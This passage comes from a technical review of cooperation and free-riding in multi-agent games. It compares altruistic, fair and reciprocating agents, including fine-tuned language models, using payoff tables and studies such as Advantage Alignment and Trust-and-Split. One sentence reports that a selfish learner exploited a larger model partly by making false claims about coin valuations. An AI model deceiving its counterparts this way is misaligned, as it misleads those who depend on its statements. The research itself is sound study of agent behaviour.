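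Backmann and colleagues' payoff measure compares a model's payoff in each round with the best and worst it could have got, given the opponent's move. Defecting always yields more within a single round, so the measure is close to 100 per cent minus the cooperation rate. Constant defection would score as ideal even against an opponent that reciprocates, so the measure doesn't show whether responding to free-riders benefited the model. Survival is a more informative outcome. In some games, a model was eliminated if its payoff fell below a threshold. GPT-4o-mini survived 86 per cent of the risky rounds in the neutral games but only 52 per cent in the moral contexts, where it cooperated more.

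*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) argues that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, become free-riders in public goods games. Backmann and colleagues' results only partly fit this claim. Their two least cooperative models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models, but o3-mini, also a reasoning model, cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they ran with its reasoning mode off.

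In groups of more than two, a model's response to free-riders may also depend on whether its own effort still achieves anything. In OpenSocialJax's mixed team, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning in the Cleanup variant but stopped restraining itself in the Harvest variant.

*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) uses a larger and harsher game, in which three cooperators and three free-riders, all language models, play 20 rounds. Each agent starts with 100 units and can contribute any share of what it holds, punish another agent, send a message to the group or rest. The game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally among all six. The two sides' constitutions, the written principles that guide the models, evolve together, so the free-riders can adapt to the cooperators between games even though the models don't change.

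Each unit contributed in this game returns 0.25 to every player. If the three cooperators each contribute 100 in the first round and the free-riders contribute nothing, every player receives 75, which leaves the cooperators with 75 each and the free-riders, who kept their 100, with 175. The cooperators would do better if nobody contributed, whereas three contributors in the five-player game still earn 0.8 each alongside two free-riders. Contributors in this game gain only if at least five of the six players contribute.

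However, an agent gives up only 0.3 units for every unit it takes from another. A free-rider gains 75 by not contributing 100, and a cooperator can cancel that gain by giving up 22.5. If this persuades the free-rider to contribute 100 in the next round, the three cooperators receive 75 between them. Punishment might therefore bring the cooperators more than they give up if the free-rider's constitution can change, but never if it is fixed.

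## The trade-off between collective return and exploitability

Agents that withdraw cooperation from free-riders give up some of the collective return, and the five-player game shows how much. Suppose 10 per cent of a very large population is selfish and agents form groups of five at random. As before, fair agents know how many selfish agents are in their group and contribute only if that number is within their tolerance.

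| Prosocial type | Average per agent | Each prosocial agent earns | Each selfish agent earns | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional altruists | 1.80 | 1.76 | 2.16 | 0.40 |
| Fair agents that tolerate one free-rider | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.57 | −0.15 |
| Fair agents that tolerate none | 1.18 | 1.31 | 0 | −1.31 |

*Exploitability* is a selfish agent's return minus a prosocial agent's return when both face the same co-players. If it is negative, free-riding leaves an agent worse off than acting prosocially.

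Among altruists, an agent has 3.6 contributing co-players on average, each of whom adds 0.6 to its return. A selfish agent therefore earns 2.16, and an altruist earns 0.4 less.

The other rows depend on the chance that all four of an agent's co-players are fair, which is 0.9⁴ or about 66 per cent, and the chance that exactly three are, which is about 29 per cent. If fair agents tolerate one free-rider, a selfish agent earns 2.4 when all four co-players are fair and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.57. A fair agent earns 2 when all four are fair and 1.4 when exactly three are, an average of 1.72. If fair agents tolerate no free-riders, they earn 2 only when all four co-players are fair, and selfish agents always earn 0.

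About 59 per cent of groups have no selfish agent, 33 per cent have one and 8 per cent have two or more. Refusing to contribute in groups with one selfish agent lowers the population's average return by 0.52, while refusing in groups with two or more lowers it by 0.09. Agents that tolerate one free-rider therefore avoid most of the loss, and free-riding still brings no advantage because a selfish agent earns nothing whenever its group includes another.

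Withdrawal is wasteful because most of the harm falls on other contributors. When four contributors stop contributing because of a single free-rider, the free-rider loses 2.4 and each contributor loses 1.4, so the contributors bear 70 per cent of the group's loss.

### When the selfish share can grow

If the share of selfish agents is fixed, altruists always produce the highest average return, because every contribution adds 2 to the group's total. They also earn more than fair agents would in their place, unless more than about 82 per cent of the population is selfish.

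The ranking changes quickly once agents copy the types that earn most. Under the replicator equation, with 10 per cent selfish agents at the start, both fair populations overtake the altruists in less than one unit of time. After one unit, average returns are 1.72 for altruists, 1.74 for fair agents that tolerate one free-rider and 1.79 for those that tolerate none. They eventually reach 0, 1.82 and 2.00 respectively, if fair agents react quickly enough.

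### Larger groups

A fixed tolerance becomes more harmful as groups grow, because a larger share of groups contain a free-rider. The next table gives the average per agent when 10 per cent of agents are selfish and each contribution still produces a benefit of 3, shared equally by the group.

| Players per group | Altruists | Tolerate one free-rider | Tolerate none | Tolerate up to a fifth of the group |
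|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.18 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.39 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| 20 | 1.80 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.74 |

If tolerance grows in proportion to the group, the loss stays small. *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* (2011), which models public goods games on a spatial network, similarly found that large groups can tolerate a few defectors.

But proportional tolerance protects large groups poorly when agents copy high earners. When fair agents tolerate one free-rider in a group of five, the population ends up 6.7 per cent selfish and earns 1.82 on average. When they tolerate four in a group of 20, it ends up about 22 per cent selfish and earns 0.89. One more free-rider seldom takes a large group past its limit, so selfish agents risk less by free-riding.

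### Aiming the response

A response that harms only the free-rider would avoid much of this trade-off. In a two-player game, withdrawing cooperation does that. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, an altruist earns 0 against a defector, while a reciprocator, which copies its partner's last move, earns about 1 if the partner always defects and 3 if the partner learns to cooperate.

In the five-player game, four reciprocators earn 2 each if the free-rider learns to contribute and almost nothing if it doesn't, while altruists earn 1.4 each. Reciprocity therefore gives a higher expected return only if the free-rider has more than a 70 per cent chance of learning. If the total benefit per contribution stays the same, this threshold rises to 85 per cent in a group of ten and 92.5 per cent in a group of 20.

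Another targeted response is to exclude free-riders from the public good. If the contributors in the first table could do this, they would still earn 1.76 each, but selfish agents would earn nothing. The average would be 1.58, lower than among altruists, because the excluded agents would lose a benefit that the others could provide without earning any less. If the selfish agents learned to contribute in response to exclusion, however, everyone would earn 2.

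People can also use a second game to respond to individual free-riders. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), groups averaging 39 people played a public goods game, and after each round each person played a Prisoner's Dilemma with two neighbours. People cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the public good, and low contributors gave more after both neighbours had defected against them. Without a second game like this, reciprocity works less well in large groups. In the simulations of *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, the success of reciprocal strategies depended critically on group size.

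Fines can also target a free-rider, but imposing them lowers the punisher's own reward. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) limits this loss by training agents to judge how serious a defection is and adjust both the probability and strength of punishment accordingly.

But agents that know who defected may still respond badly. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* found that knowing co-players' identities can favour defectors when agents learn separate behaviour towards each co-player. A cooperator has to learn to retaliate against every defector it might meet, which takes more learning than exploiting one chosen partner.

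### Learning to match a selfish co-player

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained reciprocating agents alongside a selfish learner. They call the reciprocators imitators and the selfish learner an innovator. Each imitator receives its environment reward minus a penalty proportional to

(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)².

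Niceness measures how much an agent's recent actions have helped or harmed others. Older actions count for less, losing half their weight in about 14 steps, so an imitator can respond within an episode, soon enough for the innovator to connect the response with its own behaviour.

Eccles and colleagues tested two measures of niceness. They wrote the first by hand for each game; in Cleanup, it counts how often an agent removes waste. For the second, each imitator learns to predict its own future reward from the innovator's situation, with and without knowing the innovator's action. The difference between the two predictions shows how much that action helped or harmed the imitator.

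The imitator then applies the same predictions to its own actions, as if it and the innovator had swapped places. This works only if both agents have the same possible actions and payoffs. The imitator needs the innovator's observations and actions, but not anyone else's reward. It receives a small penalty for actions that the innovator would rarely take, because it has little basis for judging them.

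In the two-player game Coins, a selfish learner and an imitator of either kind together earned more than two selfish learners and took fewer of each other's coins. But cooperation was less complete than with an earlier method by Lerer and Peysakhovich, which switches between a fully cooperative policy and a defecting one. Eccles and colleagues suggest that switching gives the selfish learner a clearer signal than gradual matching does.

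In Cleanup and Harvest, groups of four imitators trained with one innovator collected much more reward than groups of five selfish learners. In a typical Cleanup episode, the innovator went to the river from time to time and several imitators followed it. In Harvest, the group first learned to strip the orchard, then recovered as the imitators learned to recognise and match restraint.

To test whether a trained innovator would keep cleaning without the imitators, Eccles and colleagues copied one from Cleanup and let the copies continue learning together. The copies soon cleaned less, and their collective return fell. The innovator had learned to clean because the imitators responded to it, and had not acquired a lasting preference for cleaning.

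It is harder to tell whether reciprocating lowered the imitators' own returns. *The Imitation Game* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a shorter account of the same experiments, reports that all agents did better than agents in selfish groups and that imitators and innovators earned similar returns. On this evidence, the imitators gained by reciprocating. But neither paper gives their average return separately from the innovator's, and the equality measure changes only slightly when agents are exploited. The experiments also didn't include altruists for comparison, so they don't show how much collective return is lost when agents reciprocate instead of acting altruistically.

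Having only one selfish learner also makes reciprocity easier. Suppose the imitators in the five-player game match the selfish learners' average contribution from the previous round. With one selfish learner and four imitators, contributing lowers the learner's payoff by 0.4 but leads to four more contributions, which raise it by 2.4, so the learner gains 2 overall. With two selfish learners and three imitators, each learner gains only 0.5 by contributing, because its choice accounts for only half the average. With three selfish learners, each gains nothing, and with four, each loses 0.25. Eccles and colleagues did not test groups with several innovators and several imitators.

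### Measured returns for both sides

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) gives an agent, the reciprocator, a bonus for helping co-players that have helped it and for harming those that have harmed it. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary selfish learners averaged −1.98 each. When a reciprocator played a selfish learner, the reciprocator averaged −1.03 and the selfish learner −1.06. Against a more sophisticated opponent that had trained to influence how others learn, the reciprocator earned −1.06, slightly worse than the opponent's −0.98.

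Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) measure the trade-off most directly in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to play games including Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins, each worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other. They exchange messages about how much they value the coins, then claim as many as they like. If their claims add up to more than ten, each gets a share in proportion to its claim. Over many rounds, both do best if the player that values the coins more takes all of them each time.

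Piche and colleagues trained some agents on their own reward and others on the sum of both players' rewards. They trained a third group with Advantage Alignment, a method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the agent's usual behaviour in the same situation. Ordinary policy-gradient training reinforces actions according to their advantage for the agent itself. Advantage Alignment instead uses

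own advantage + β × (sum of own recent advantages) × (co-player's advantage),

where β sets the strength of the second part and older advantages count for less. If recent play has gone well for the agent, the second part favours actions that help its co-player. If it has gone badly, it favours actions that harm its co-player. Training therefore tends to produce reciprocity, although the agent still pursues its own reward.

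The table gives average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Training | With its own type | With a selfish agent | Selfish partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

These figures show the same reversal as the five-player game. If agents meet in random pairs and the share of selfish agents is fixed, agents trained on the sum of rewards earn more than those trained with Advantage Alignment until about 49 per cent of the population is selfish. But selfish agents always earn more than the agents trained on the sum of rewards, so they would take over if agents copied whichever strategy earned more. Selfish agents earn less than agents trained with Advantage Alignment unless more than about 90 per cent of the population is selfish.

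The comparison may understate the returns possible with reciprocity, because two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play. If the agents in those two runs earned 27.5 with their own type, the other six runs averaged about 46. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment also exploited unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 while the cooperators earned 37.1.

The selfish agents in the table had stopped learning. Piche and colleagues also trained new selfish learners against fixed Advantage Alignment agents, and these learned to cooperate. A selfish learner trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that they did not fine-tune, learned to exploit it, partly by making false claims about which player valued the coins more.

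*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* reports similar results for smaller networks. Its agent estimates its partner's returns by swapping the players' positions in its own value function. It learns a cooperative policy that adds this estimate to its own return and a hostile policy that subtracts it. When its partner's moves have left it worse off than expected for long enough, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then tries cooperation again.

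In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always used the cooperative policy earned 0.7 while its selfish partner earned 3.7. With switching, the pair earned 5.99 in total. The maximum is 6, which requires both to cooperate, so each must have earned about 3.

Switching helped less in a small two-player version of Cleanup. Even with only two players, punishing a partner also interrupts the cleaning that both depend on. The total score was 14 for two selfish learners, 16 for a selfish learner with a switching agent and 18 for a selfish learner with an unconditional cooperator. These differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

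Each of these methods specifies in advance how an agent should account for its co-player's responses. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) instead trained agents against varied co-players, so the agents learned to adapt to a new one within an episode. This made them vulnerable to extortion, but the pressure they put on one another led them to cooperate.

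There is less evidence from larger groups. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* tested five trained agents alongside two over-harvesting bots in Melting Pot's Commons Harvest. On a scale where random agents score 0 and a selfish agent trained for the test scores 1, the Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63, more than agents trained on summed rewards. That score is for the best of ten trained agents and excludes what the bots earned. The bots could not learn, so the result doesn't show whether the agents can teach free-riders to harvest less.

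### One owner or many

A designer who controls every agent has good reason to accept exploitability. If a training fault makes one agent selfish, the altruists keep producing, and the designer can find and replace the faulty agent without needing them to punish it. Fair agents might also react to harmless mistakes. If each of five agents accidentally fails to contribute in 1 per cent of rounds, about 5 per cent of rounds have at least one failure. If fair agents with no tolerance mistook these failures for free-riding, they would withdraw for no benefit.

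The designer must still avoid copying agents according to their individual rewards, which would let selfish agents spread.

When agents are deployed among strangers, the strangers' owners can see that free-riding benefits their agents and train more of them to do it. When 10 per cent of agents are selfish, altruists still earn slightly more than fair agents would in their place (1.76 compared with 1.72). The case for less exploitable agents therefore depends on how outsiders will respond. The case is strong in pairs, where reciprocity protects an agent even if its partner never changes. In a larger group, withdrawing cooperation from a free-rider that can't learn only adds to the contributors' losses.

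How much contributors lose by withdrawing cooperation also depends on the environment. In Cleanup, altruists may still produce enough apples for themselves despite a free-rider. In Harvest: Open, Guo and colleagues found that one defector severely reduced everyone else's returns, so continued restraint preserves less and contributors lose less by abandoning it.

A strategy can be hard to exploit and still reach full cooperation. Zhang and Perc (2016), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, simulated groups that sometimes came into conflict with each other. Within each group, members played public goods games and could base their contributions on what others gave. The strategy that eventually dominated could not be exploited when competition within groups was strong, but it could also reach full contribution, which helped it win conflicts between groups.
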